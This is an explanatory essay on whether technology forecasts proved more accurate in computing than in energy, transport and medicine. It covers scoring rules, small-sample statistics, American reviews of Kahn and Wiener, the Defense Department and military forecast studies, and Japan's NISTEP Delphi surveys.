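# How the accuracy of technology forecasts differs between computing, energy, transport and medicine

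## What does it mean to say that one field was forecast more accurately than another?

Technology forecasting, as defined in the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), includes predicting what machines, materials and techniques will be invented, when, how well they will work and how fast people will adopt them. It became an organized discipline around the end of the Second World War. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of wartime technology with suggestions for future research. The RAND Corporation, founded a few years later to assist the Air Force, developed several of the methods that forecasters still use, and companies took up the practice in the 1960s and 1970s.

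Most of the dates in those early forecasts have now passed, and several reviewers have checked which ones came true. They usually sort the forecasts by field (a broad area of technology such as computing, energy, transport or medicine) and often conclude that forecasters did better on computing and communications than on the rest. The usefulness of that conclusion depends on what "better" means.

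Many of the forecasts that reviewers score come from Delphi surveys, which RAND developed to avoid the faults of expert panels. In a panel meeting, one forceful member can sway the others, discussion drifts off the question, and people conform. In a Delphi survey, the experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. The organizers then send everyone an anonymous summary and ask whether they wish to change their answers. They repeat this for a set number of rounds, or until the answers agree or stop changing, and take the median as the group's forecast. Organizers expect the answers to converge from round to round, but experts can converge on a wrong date. The National Research Council records a complaint that the push for consensus suppresses useful information.

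Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run national forecasting surveys since the 1970s. The twelfth covers about 836 topics in eight fields and looks ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's call for respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). Respondents say how important each topic is and when they expect it to come about, among other things. The first round ran from June 20 to July 31, 2024. The institute planned to ask the people who answered it the same questions again in August and September.

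### Four kinds of claim

Suppose that four people in 1980 make predictions about flying cars for the year 2010. One predicts that somebody will build a flying car, another that one will cover 300 kilometers without refueling, a third that dealers will sell them, and the fourth that they will be everywhere. Some of these forecasts may be right and others wrong, even though all four are about the same technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which scored predictions that looked ten or more years ahead, also uses flying cars as an illustration: a forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

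A forecast that something will become possible needs only one working example, perhaps in a laboratory, to come true. A forecast that a measured figure will reach some level can be checked only if someone is still taking the measurement on the forecast date. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 as precise enough to mark right or wrong. A forecast that a product will go on sale also depends on a manufacturer expecting a profit, and often on a regulator's approval.

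Whether a forecast of wide use comes true depends on how people respond to the technology. The essay *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* treats this human factor as the main difficulty, because people may reject an invention or use it in ways the inventor never intended. Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. But the date of "wide use" depends on the threshold a reviewer chooses, and a technology may reach half of households a decade after it reaches a tenth.

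Technology forecasts broadly concern either capability, which is what a technology can do in a test or demonstration, or deployment, which is its regular use at scale. The efficiency of the best laboratory solar cell measures capability, while the average fuel consumption of cars on the road reflects deployment. In one of its earlier surveys, NISTEP asked experts for separate dates for technological realization and social application. Old lists of predictions seldom separate the two. If the computing entries on such a list mostly concern performance and the transport entries mostly concern adoption, a reviewer who compares the two fields is partly comparing capability forecasts with deployment forecasts.

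### The terms reviewers use

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between the year it is made and the year it refers to. The *hit rate* is the share of forecasts that a reviewer judges correct, under a stated rule about what counts and by when. The *realization rate* is the share of forecast developments that have happened by the time of the review, whether or not they happened on the predicted date. This rate usually rises over time, so two reviews of the same list, twenty years apart, can correctly report different rates.

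Partial successes complicate both measures. The Institute for Future Engineering's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) assesses topics from old Japanese surveys, using verdicts that include "realized," "partly realized" and "not realized." The realization rate depends on whether partly realized topics are counted. Mullins cites a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005. They reached 36%, and Mullins classes the forecast as partly realized.

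*Timing error* is the actual date minus the predicted date, so it is positive when the technology came later than forecast. Something forecast for 1990 that arrived in 1987 has a timing error of −3 years. One arrival ten years late and another ten years early average to zero, which is why Mullins also reports the size of the errors without their sign. A worse problem is that a development that never happened has no timing error. A field in which most predictions failed outright can therefore show a small average error, based on the few that succeeded.

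*Direction of error* records whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little. They expected too much if a technology arrived late or never, and too little if it arrived early or a figure passed the predicted level. Forecasters in two fields may have the same hit rate but err in opposite directions.

A hit rate also depends on how close to the predicted date an event must fall to count as a success. Mullins allows a margin of 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Assuming the event was equally likely in any of 59 years, Mullins calculated that a blind guess would land inside this window 12% of the time for a ten-year forecast and 32% of the time for a thirty-year one. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, does not find this baseline convincing, but the window still widens with the horizon,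 which would favour a field whose forecasters looked further ahead.

### Ten invented forecasts

The table below lists ten made-up forecasts, five in computing and five in transport. In this example, all ten were published in 1980 and a reviewer marked them in 2020.

| Forecast | Predicted year | Year it happened | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing A | 2000 | 1988 | −12 |
| Computing B | 1995 | 1987 | −8 |
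| Computing C | 2000 | 1999 | −1 |
| Computing D | 1990 | not by 2020 | none |
| Computing E | 2005 | not by 2020 | none |
| Transport F | 1990 | 1994 | +4 |
| Transport G | 2000 | 2003 | +3 |
| Transport H | 1995 | 1994 | −1 |
| Transport I | 2000 | 2015 | +15 |
| Transport J | 2005 | not by 2020 | none |

Three reasonable rules give these scores:

| Rule | Computing | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Happened at all by 2020 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
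| Happened by the predicted date | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Happened within five years of the date, early or late | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Transport was forecast more accurately if the reviewer asks only whether the predicted events ever happened. Computing was forecast much more accurately if the reviewer asks whether they happened by the predicted date, but much less accurately if the date has to be roughly right. The computing forecasters in this example did well on deadlines largely because they set them too late. Any test that only requires events to happen by the predicted date rewards this caution, so a forecaster who predicted everything for the distant future would score very well.

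The right rule depends on what the forecast was for. Someone who wants to know whether experts can tell feasible technologies from unrealistic ones will care whether the predictions came true at all, while a railway planner deciding when to order equipment needs the predicted date to be close.

Smaller choices also change the scores. If the reviewer had scored the predictions in 2010, Transport I would have counted as a failure, and the two fields would have tied on realization at three out of five. Transport F fails under Mullins's 30% rule, because a ten-year forecast can be at most three years late and this one was four years late. The average timing error is −7 years for computing and about +5 years for transport, but these averages leave out the three predictions that never came true.

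### How small samples limit the comparison

Five forecasts per field is too few, but real reviews often have not many more. For example, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 forecasts in 1967. If a reviewer sorts it into nine fields, each has about eleven forecasts. Suppose that nine of the eleven in one field came true, a hit rate of 82%. With so few forecasts, that is only a rough estimate of how often forecasts of that sort come true in general.

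Statisticians answer with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions, it would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual textbook formula serves badly here: for nine out of eleven it gives an upper limit of 105%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that it is unreliable even in fairly large samples, and for samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either of two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval. With X hits among n forecasts, p = X/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

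(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± [z√n / (n + z²)] × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

For X = 9 and n = 11, the center is 0.736 and the half-width is 0.213, so the interval runs from about 52% to 95%. The Jeffreys interval, the other method that Brown and colleagues recommend, gives 53% to 96%. On this evidence, the true rate could be anywhere from just over half to nearly 100%.

A second field with five hits out of eleven, or 45%, has a Wilson interval of 21% to 72%, which overlaps widely with the first field's. If the two fields were equally easy to forecast, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as 82% to 45% about 18% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts. With 82 hits out of 100, the first field's interval would narrow to between 73% and 88%, but few reviews have 100 forecasts in a single field.

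Nine fields make 36 pairs, and some may differ widely by luck, so singling out the field that stands out can also mislead. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, and with samples of eleven hardly any gap would remain significant. The significance calculation also assumes that forecasts succeed or fail independently. Several computing predictions on one list may all depend on chips getting cheaper, in which case eleven forecasts carry less information than eleven independent ones would.

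### Labels, boldness and vagueness

Reviewers also have to decide which field each forecast belongs to. A reviewer who thinks the software is the hard part of a driverless car would call it a computing forecast, while one who thinks about roads would call it a transport forecast. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, a review of the Kahn and Wiener list, uses nine fields. It has no field for energy, and it separates aerospace from transportation and health from biotechnology. These choices aren't wrong, but another reviewer could group the forecasts differently and get different scores. If Transport H in the invented example were a navigation computer for cars, moving it to computing would lower transport's score on the "by the date" rule from one in five to none in four, and raise computing's from three in five to four in six. The risk of bias is greatest when reviewers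 assign fields after they know the outcomes, because they can easily count a success that involves a chip as a computing success.

Fields may also differ in how bold their predictions were. As Muehlhauser points out, one way to make many correct forecasts is to make only easy ones, and forecasters in a subject with plenty of data may score well without being any better at forecasting. Comparing each forecast with a naive baseline, such as a straight extension of the existing trend or a poll of educated people from the same year, would help correct for this, but such baselines are usually missing for old forecasts. Delphi surveys do not solve the problem, because experts in each field tend to choose that field's topics. Eight separate panels chose the topics for the survey that NISTEP launched in 2024, and one panel may have been more willing than another to include unlikely developments.

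Vagueness is harder to correct for. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. "Wide access" could mean thousands, millions or billions of users, and each reading gives a different date. Another prediction from 1964 was of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. This could mean vaccines against particular diseases, which doctors had decades before 1964, as Mullins notes, or one vaccine against all of them, which did not exist by 2000.

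Mullins interprets loose wording with a fixed dictionary, in which "soon" means one to five years and "significant" means more than 15%. This makes the scoring consistent, but it cannot recover what the forecaster meant. The dictionary also treats "will," "should" and "likely" as plain predictions that the event will happen, and excludes anything that "may" or "could" happen. If medical experts write "could" where engineers write "will," the scoring omits the medical experts' doubtful guesses but counts the engineers'.

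Most old forecasts also didn't include a numerical probability. Without one, it is hard to judge a forecaster whose predictions come true half the time, since that is a poor result if they claimed 90% confidence but a good one if they claimed 50%. According to *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, research on accuracy is in effect limited to forecasts with a clearly defined event and a numerical probability, and most real forecasts have neither. Reviewers of the old lists have had to work without probabilities, and they have often had to guess which event the forecaster meant.

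## Did computing forecasts come true more often in reviews of American predictions?

In three reviews by American researchers, forecasts about computers or information technology came true more often than forecasts about other technologies. One review covers a well-known 1967 list, another covers a large collection of forecasts that analysts assembled for the US Defense Department, and the third covers what military writers of the 1990s expected by 2020. The reviewers defined "computing" differently and used different tests of success. Only one review compared computing with anything like transport or medicine.

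### The hundred innovations of 1967

Herman Kahn became known in the 1950s and 1960s as a nuclear strategist at RAND. In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organization, and a few years later he turned to long-range forecasting. He and Anthony Wiener compiled five years of the institute's work into *The Year 2000* (1967), which one of Kahn's biographers called the fundamental text of futurology. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely in the last third of the twentieth century.

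Richard Albright had a panel of eight judges score the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The judges had industrial and academic backgrounds in a range of sciences, and they worked independently. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, they used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that had come true
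2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet": something that had not happened but still might
4. "Oops": wrong
5. "What?": so wide of the mark that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking

Albright averaged the judges' marks for each forecast and counted the forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication passed, and none of the other eight fields did better than about 50%. Those eight were transportation (with infrastructure), aerospace, defense, materials, health, the environment, lifestyle, and biotechnology (with agriculture).

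The four best-rated forecasts were of cheap, high-capacity communication at every scale from the home to the world, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and multiple uses for lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent of lasers). The four worst-rated were of human hibernation for hours or days; human hibernation for months or years; nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power; and an inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defense against ballistic missiles.

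The forecast of "pervasive business use" of computers required wide deployment, while a single hibernating volunteer would have been enough to make one of the hibernation forecasts come true. These examples suggest that the computing forecasts did well even though they required more than a laboratory demonstration. However, many large companies already used computers in 1967, so the computing forecast predicted wider use of an existing technology, whereas nobody had ever hibernated.

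### How far to trust the 80%

Under the averaging rule, a forecast can fail even when most judges thought it had come true. If seven judges mark it "Okay" and the eighth marks it "Not Yet," the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. If four judges mark a forecast "Bingo" and four mark it "Not Yet," the average is exactly 2 and it passes, although half the panel thought it had not happened. The score therefore combines whether the event occurred with how much the prediction impressed the judges. If the judges found the computing predictions especially impressive, the extra "Bingo" marks would have offset some "Not Yet" marks.

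Muehlhauser objects to averaging the marks because they only rank the forecasts, and the steps between them may not be equal. He guesses that a better method would not change the overall results much. That seems right for a gap of 30 points or more, but perhaps not for the exact figure of 80%.

Loose wording may matter more. Muehlhauser notes that the judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted. They agreed most on plainly worded ones, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills." Under Albright's rule, one dissenting judge can keep a forecast from being accepted, so disagreement about meaning tends to lower the score. If the forecasts about health or lifestyle were worded more vaguely than those about satellites and computers, that alone would have lowered their scores.

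Muehlhauser also points out that the list has no baseline, so it is hard to know which forecasts were obvious at the time. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these innovations would arrive before 2000. Elsewhere in the book they deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but they follow the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, to which they give odds of between one in six and five in six. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener gave the main hundred better odds than that, and probably expected 90 to 95 of them to happen. If so, they were a little overconfident about computers and communication, and in every other field they expected nearly twice as many successes as they got, or more.

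The strength of the result also depends on how many of the 100 forecasts were about computers and communication. If there were ten, with eight accurate, the other fields together had 37 accurate out of 90, or 41%. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 4% of the time. But computers and communication stood out among the nine fields only after the forecasts were scored, so the test should allow for nine comparisons. A Bonferroni correction raises the probability to 36%, which is very weak evidence. If there were twenty such forecasts, with sixteen accurate, the others had 29 out of 80, or 36%. The probability is then below 0.1% before the correction and below 1% after it.

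Two other people have scored Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, scored the same hundred and found that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. He had worked with Albright and already knew the panel's result, so his check was not blind. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the book and counted 12 (37.5%) as successes, but he also required the date to be roughly right. The overall rate of 45% therefore looks sound. Neither check tests the gap between fields. The only evidence for that gap is the judgment of Albright's eight panelists.

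In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argues that anyone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport, pharmacology and everyday life, as the Hudson Institute did, would have expected far more than happened. He says electronics was the only area where this method would have led to an underestimate. Albright's judges accepted anything that had happened by 2000, however early, so some of the 80% may reflect cautious forecasting. Albright prefers the explanation that falling costs and rising performance were already visible in computing by 1967.

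### Forecasts collected for the Defense Department

The Tauri Group, a consulting firm that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology, reviewed old technology forecasts twice for the Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. In the first review, forecasts about computers and autonomous systems did better than those in other technology categories. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts in that review checked whether 310 forecasts had come true, and that for the second, completed in August 2012, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them.

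The published version is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). The analysts recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including the technology area, the method, the time horizon, the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. The analysts also observed that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but their data did not explain why.

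These findings are compatible, even though technology area was one of the attributes that failed to reach significance, because testing whether areas differ in general is not the same as comparing one area with all the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 310 forecasts are split evenly among ten areas, and that 16 of 31 succeed in computing (52%) and 10 of 31 succeed in each of the other areas (32%). A chi-squared test of computing against everything else gives a probability of about 3% that chance would produce so wide a gap. A test of whether the ten areas differ at all gives about 86%, because nine of them are identical and one exception among ten is unremarkable.

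An analyst could honestly report both results, but the 3% would have its usual meaning only if the analyst had decided to single out computing before seeing the scores. Fye and colleagues present the computing advantage as something they noticed, so it should be treated as a lead to follow up rather than an established difference. The advantage may also reflect the forecasting method or time horizon, if computing forecasters more often used measured trends or looked less far ahead.

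The two Tauri projects should probably not be counted as separate confirmations, because the finding about computers and robots seems to come only from the first, smaller project, which covered roughly 300 forecasts. Mullins, a co-author of the journal article, traces the article to that project. New Space Economy also credits the larger project with the finding, but in wording close to the article's own summary.

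The same firm's later study for Open Philanthropy does not show whether computing forecasts came true more often, because it puts all technologies except energy into a single category. Mullins counted 47 successes among 128 technology forecasts (37%) and 10 among 32 energy forecasts (31%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Success rates differed much more between the documents that contained the forecasts. A NASA study that extended measured trends had 19 successes out of 28 (68%), while RAND's 1964 survey of experts had 11 out of 61 (18%). If a review takes most of its computing forecasts from a document like the NASA study and most of its medical forecasts from one like the RAND survey, computing will look more predictable even if it isn't.

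### Warfare in 2020

The most detailed comparison is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many people wrote about the future of war, and several chose 2020 as their target year. Kott and Perconti looked for works from 1990 to 2000 that made specific technical predictions for about that date. They used five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army study group, and Ralph Peters's adventure novel *The War in 2020*.

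They extracted 81 statements from these sources, including one that some tank shells would be laser-guided. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air operations, and anything too vague to judge or too secret to check in public sources. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that something might be possible if research went well became a statement that it would be available by 2020. If the forecasts about weapons and vehicles had more caveats than those about sensors and networks, removing them would have lowered the weapons and vehicles score more.

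Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if someone in any technologically developed country was selling the system, was using it in the field, even experimentally, or had brought it to Technology Readiness Level 8. On the Defense Department's nine-level scale, Level 8 means that the complete system has passed its tests but has not yet been used successfully in a real mission. They tested capability rather than deployment because armies often put off buying new equipment until a war makes it necessary, so deployment depends partly on politics.

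Ten senior Army scientists, each with a doctorate and 20 to 30 years of experience, assessed the statements in the areas they knew. They could give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Each statement received at least four of the 637 assessments. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to the assessors who knew the subject best and to clear published evidence.

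The average score was 0.76. The categories differed widely:

| Category | Group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons aimed at visible targets | Physical | 0.50 |
| Weapons aimed at targets out of sight | Physical | 0.75 |
| Protection | Physical | 0.67 |
| Platforms (vehicles, aircraft, drones) | Physical | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Informational | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | Informational | 0.95 |
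| Command and control | Informational | 0.81 |

Kott and Perconti combined the categories into the two groups shown. The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87, and the 43 about technologies with physical effects averaged 0.65.

To test the gap, they classified each score as a success or a failure. If half credit counts as a success, 36 of the 38 informational forecasts succeeded (95%) and 30 of the 43 physical ones did (70%), and the probability of so large a difference by chance is 0.0044. If a success needs more than half credit, the counts are 32 of 38 (84%) and 27 of 43 (63%), with a probability of 0.035. Under the more generous rule, the Wilson intervals do not overlap, running from 83% to 99% for informational forecasts and from 55% to 81% for physical ones.

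These are the strongest statistics in any of the American reviews, though they are probably a little too strong. Kott and Perconti combined seven categories into two after seeing that the information-heavy ones scored higher, and a grouping suggested by the data tends to look more significant than it is. But Albright's result had already given them reason to expect such a split, so they were not simply searching for one.

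The line between the groups is also blurry. The cyber and electronic warfare category includes a microwave beam weapon and an electromagnetic pulse weapon, which are hardware with physical effects. The physical group includes automated target recognition, an unmanned tank and a robotic scout vehicle, which all rely heavily on computing. Most assessors rated the unmanned tank and the robotic scout as fully true. Moving these two statements to the informational group, as Fye and colleagues did by grouping robots with computers, would widen the gap slightly.

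Some of the physical forecasts contradicted each other. O'Hanlon expected that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms, while Peters expected both on aircraft. At most one side of each disagreement could be right, so the physical group could score at most 41 out of 43. The informational group had one such disagreement, over whether battlefield networks would be able to carry images, so its maximum was 37 out of 38. The difference between these maximums explains about two percentage points of the gap between the groups.

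How bold the forecasts were may explain more of the difference. The informational statements include a forecast from O'Hanlon's late-1990s analysis that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. The physical ones include an armored exoskeleton and a crewed combat vehicle that an airframe would carry more than 1,500 kilometers. Nobody asked experts in the 1990s how likely each of these seemed, so this review, like Albright's, lacks that baseline.

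The assessors also finished by mid-2018, when the forecasts for 2020 had up to two years left. That could have lowered the scores for physical technologies by a few points if their last stages of testing were slower. Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious omission: they did not look for technologies that appeared by 2020 but that no one on the list had forecast, so a field could have a high hit rate and still have produced the biggest surprises.

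Kott and Perconti's overall score of 0.76 is far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead. Much of the difference may come from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues used the same 30% window as Mullins, so they would count a 1995 forecast for 2020 as correct only if the technology arrived between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott and Perconti would count it as correct even if the technology arrived in 2005. Their rule, like Albright's, favors fields where forecasters underestimated progress.

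*The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) repeated the figures of 87% and 65% for a wider audience. It added that the forecasts described features, such as whether a shell would be laser-guided, without giving figures for range or power. The gap therefore does not show that forecasters predicted performance numbers better in computing. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College, puts the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76% or better, depending on the definition. Under two more generous definitions in the 2018 study, 81% of the statements were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and making progress.

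### Before electronic computers

All of these forecasts date from a period when computers were improving quickly. If forecasts about communications had also been more accurate than those about transport or medicine in the age of the telephone and the radio, the microchip alone could not explain the advantage. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Its main results concern who made the predictions and what kind of claim they made, and do not settle whether accuracy differed between fields.

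Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and that expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. If that still held after 1940, better experts are unlikely to explain computing's better record in the later reviews. Wise also found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. A list that compares technical forecasts about computers with forecasts about the social effects of medicine or travel would therefore show a gap even if the technologies were equally predictable.

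### Comparing the three reviews

| Review | Computing or information | Other technologies | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | about 80% | 50% or less in each of eight fields | average mark of 2 or lower for coming true by 2000 |
| Fye and colleagues | more accurate (computers and robots) | less accurate | event within 30% of the horizon, early or late |
| Kott and Perconti | 0.87 average (38 forecasts) | 0.65 average (43 forecasts) | available by 2020 |

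The agreement carries some weight because the forecasts come from different decades and different people judged them. Computing forecasters might have done well in Albright's and Kott and Perconti's reviews because they expected too little and so met their deadlines easily. But Fye and colleagues counted a very early arrival as a failure, and computing still came out ahead, so excessive caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, technology area was not statistically significant in Fye and colleagues' review, which is the one that best answers this objection.

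The reviews give much less support to the more specific claim that computing was easier to forecast than energy, transport and medicine. Kott and Perconti compared information technology with weapons, armor and military vehicles, and Fye and colleagues compared computers and robots with all other technologies combined. Only Albright scored transport and health as separate fields, and his nine fields did not include energy. The American evidence on transport and medicine consists of one list of 100 forecasts, written by two men at one institute and scored by eight judges.

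## What do Japan's expert surveys show, field by field?

Japan's national surveys contain much more evidence about energy, transport and medicine than the American reviews do, because experts there have answered questions about all three since 1971. The Science and Technology Agency, a government body, started the series, and NISTEP took charge of it with the fifth survey. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reviewed the first five surveys, which contain 4,320 topics in all:

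| Survey | Topics | Responses | Looked ahead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 644 | 2,482 | 2000 |
| Second (1977) | 656 | 1,316 | 2005 |
| Third (1982) | 800 | 1,727 | 2010 |
| Fourth (1987) | 1,071 | 2,007 | 2015 |
| Fifth (1992) | 1,149 | 2,385 | 2020 |

Each topic describes one development in a sentence, and most specify a stage: scientific explanation, technical development, practical use or widespread use. The 1992 survey included "Development of an HIV vaccine", for which the median date from the second round was 2003.

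Some respondents were not specialists. In *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology as Influenced by the Expertise*, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) studied the 1992 survey and concluded that groups made up only of experts would give more reliable results. However, few of the survey's forecast dates had passed by then, so they can hardly have tested this against actual outcomes. Wise also found no link between expertise and accuracy in older American predictions.

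Since 1992, each new survey has included a check on old ones. In the check that Yokoo describes, the twelve panels that prepared the ninth survey divided the old topics among themselves and agreed on whether each had been fully realized, partially realized or not realized by the end of 2009. About 70% of the topics were at least partially realized. This share was high in environment, safety, health and life science. Information and communications had a high rate of full realization, while transport and energy had low rates.

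The panels did not compare predicted dates with actual ones, because the actual year was often hard to establish. Their results therefore do not show whether a development came on time.

### The counts for each field

Yokoo describes the differences between fields without giving percentages. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) gives the counts for the first two surveys, based on expert subcommittees' judgments of what had happened by 1996. The last column below shows the rate recalculated using every topic in the survey, including those that NISTEP left out of its own percentages.

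| Field | Survey | Topics judged | Fully realized | At least partly realized | At least partly, of all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medical care | First | 83 | 19% | 82% | 66% |
| Health and medical care | Second | 41 | 17% | 83% | 59% |
| Life science | Second | 22 | 23% | 77% | 63% |
| Information | First | 105 | 34% | 65% | 61% |
| Information | Second | 53 | 42% | 64% | 57% |
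| Energy | First | 24 | 13% | 25% | 19% |
| Energy | Second | 21 | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Transport | First | 20 | 10% | 25% | 24% |
| Transport | Second | 20 | 5% | 40% | 30% |
| All fields | First | 588 | 26% | 64% | 58% |
| All fields | Second | 549 | 21% | 63% | 53% |

Forecasts in energy and transport did badly under every scoring rule. The samples are small, but the gap between these fields and information is too wide to be chance. In the first survey, the Wilson interval for the share of topics at least partly realized was 12% to 45% for energy and 11% to 47% for transport, compared with 55% to 73% for information.

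Whether computing or medicine does better depends on how partial realization is counted. Information leads clearly if only full realization counts, while health leads clearly if partial realization counts equally. With half credit for partial realization, the two are almost level. Health scores 51% and information 50% in the first survey, and health scores 50% and information 53% in the second. Energy and transport remain lower, at about 18% to 23%.

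These results fit part of the American evidence. As in Albright's review, transport did worse than computing, and so did medicine if only topics that came true in full are counted. But the Japanese subcommittees found that four out of five of the medical topics they judged had come true at least in part, whereas Albright's result might suggest that medical forecasters were simply wrong more often.

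Such rankings can shift between reviews, as the environment category shows. Yokoo puts it among the successful fields, but in NISTEP's earlier count only 55% of the environmental topics from the second survey were at least partly realized, below the average. Either much of the progress came after 1996 or the later panels were more generous.

### What counts as "partially realized"

NISTEP allowed a topic to be judged "partially realized" if it contained several developments and only some had happened, if its wording was too vague to tell whether it had been realized, or if part of what it required had come about.

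Health topics received this verdict far more often than others. In the first survey it went to 63% of the health topics judged, 30% of the information topics and 13% of the energy topics. Wording may explain some of the difference. One energy topic in the second survey specified nuclear batteries with an output of 1 kilowatt and a life of at least ten years, which leaves little room for interpretation. A health topic from the same survey described a nationwide emergency medical network that would carry patients rapidly to an appropriate hospital, and a judge could reasonably call many different systems a partial success.

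Medical advances may also be more likely to succeed in part, since a gene therapy can work for one inherited disease and not for others, while a power station that is never built produces nothing. NISTEP's counts don't distinguish real partial progress from lenient marking, so the 82% for health is best read as an upper limit.

The choice of topics to judge also raised the rates. NISTEP judged every topic that experts had expected by 1996, but it included topics expected later only if they had already come about, at least in part. In the first survey, this removed 20 of the 103 health topics but only six of the 111 information topics. Counting all topics shrinks health's lead over information from 17 percentage points to five in the first survey, and from 19 to two in the second. The rate for space topics in the second survey drops the most, from 94% to 53%. Counting all topics is too harsh,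 because it treats a topic forecast for 2005 as a failure if it had not come about by 1996. The fairest figures probably lie between the two columns.

Results also varied within the information field. In the first survey, 40% of the topics about information technology and 50% of those about its underlying basic technology were fully realized, but only 20% of those about social and economic uses were. Computing's advantage in full realization thus came mainly from technical topics. When partly realized topics are included, the topics about uses did slightly better than the technical ones, at 70% against about 62%.

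The English edition of NISTEP's review calls one field "software science," which could mislead readers. Yokoo translates the name as "soft science," which probably means the study of planning and decisions rather than programming. The field had the worst record in the second survey, with 22% of its topics at least partly realized. Counting those topics in the information field would lower its rate from 64% to 50%.

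### Life-science topics that came early

Experts in the life sciences seem to have set many of their dates too late. In the 1992 survey they expected 46 topics, nearly half of those in the field, to come about in 2010 or later. By the end of 2009, the panels judged that 29 of the 46 were already at least partly realized. Experts in energy and space had also predicted long waits, but only one or two topics in those fields came early.

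The size of the error is uncertain because nobody recorded when the 29 topics came about. Yokoo lists 13 topics from all fields that arrived more than five years ahead of the forecast. Nine were in life science or health, but only five were among the 46 above. The other 24 early life-science topics were therefore probably due between 2010 and 2014, and some may have been only about a year early.

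All 13 topics on Yokoo's list were only partially realized. One was to explain how individuals age and apply that knowledge in anti-aging therapy. Another was to discover how thought relates to the activity of neurons. Research on both had advanced by 2009, but a stricter panel could have judged that neither had been realized. The list is good evidence that progress began earlier than experts expected, but weaker evidence that the whole task would be finished earlier than they expected.

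In a similar case, NISTEP's 1997 review lists "external fertilization, ectogenesis, or artificial womb" among the topics realized early. Experts in 1971 had expected it in 2001 or later. Doctors had achieved external fertilization by 1978, when the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born, but nobody had built an artificial womb that could replace pregnancy. NISTEP probably counted the topic as realized because the word "or" meant that achieving one of the three was enough.

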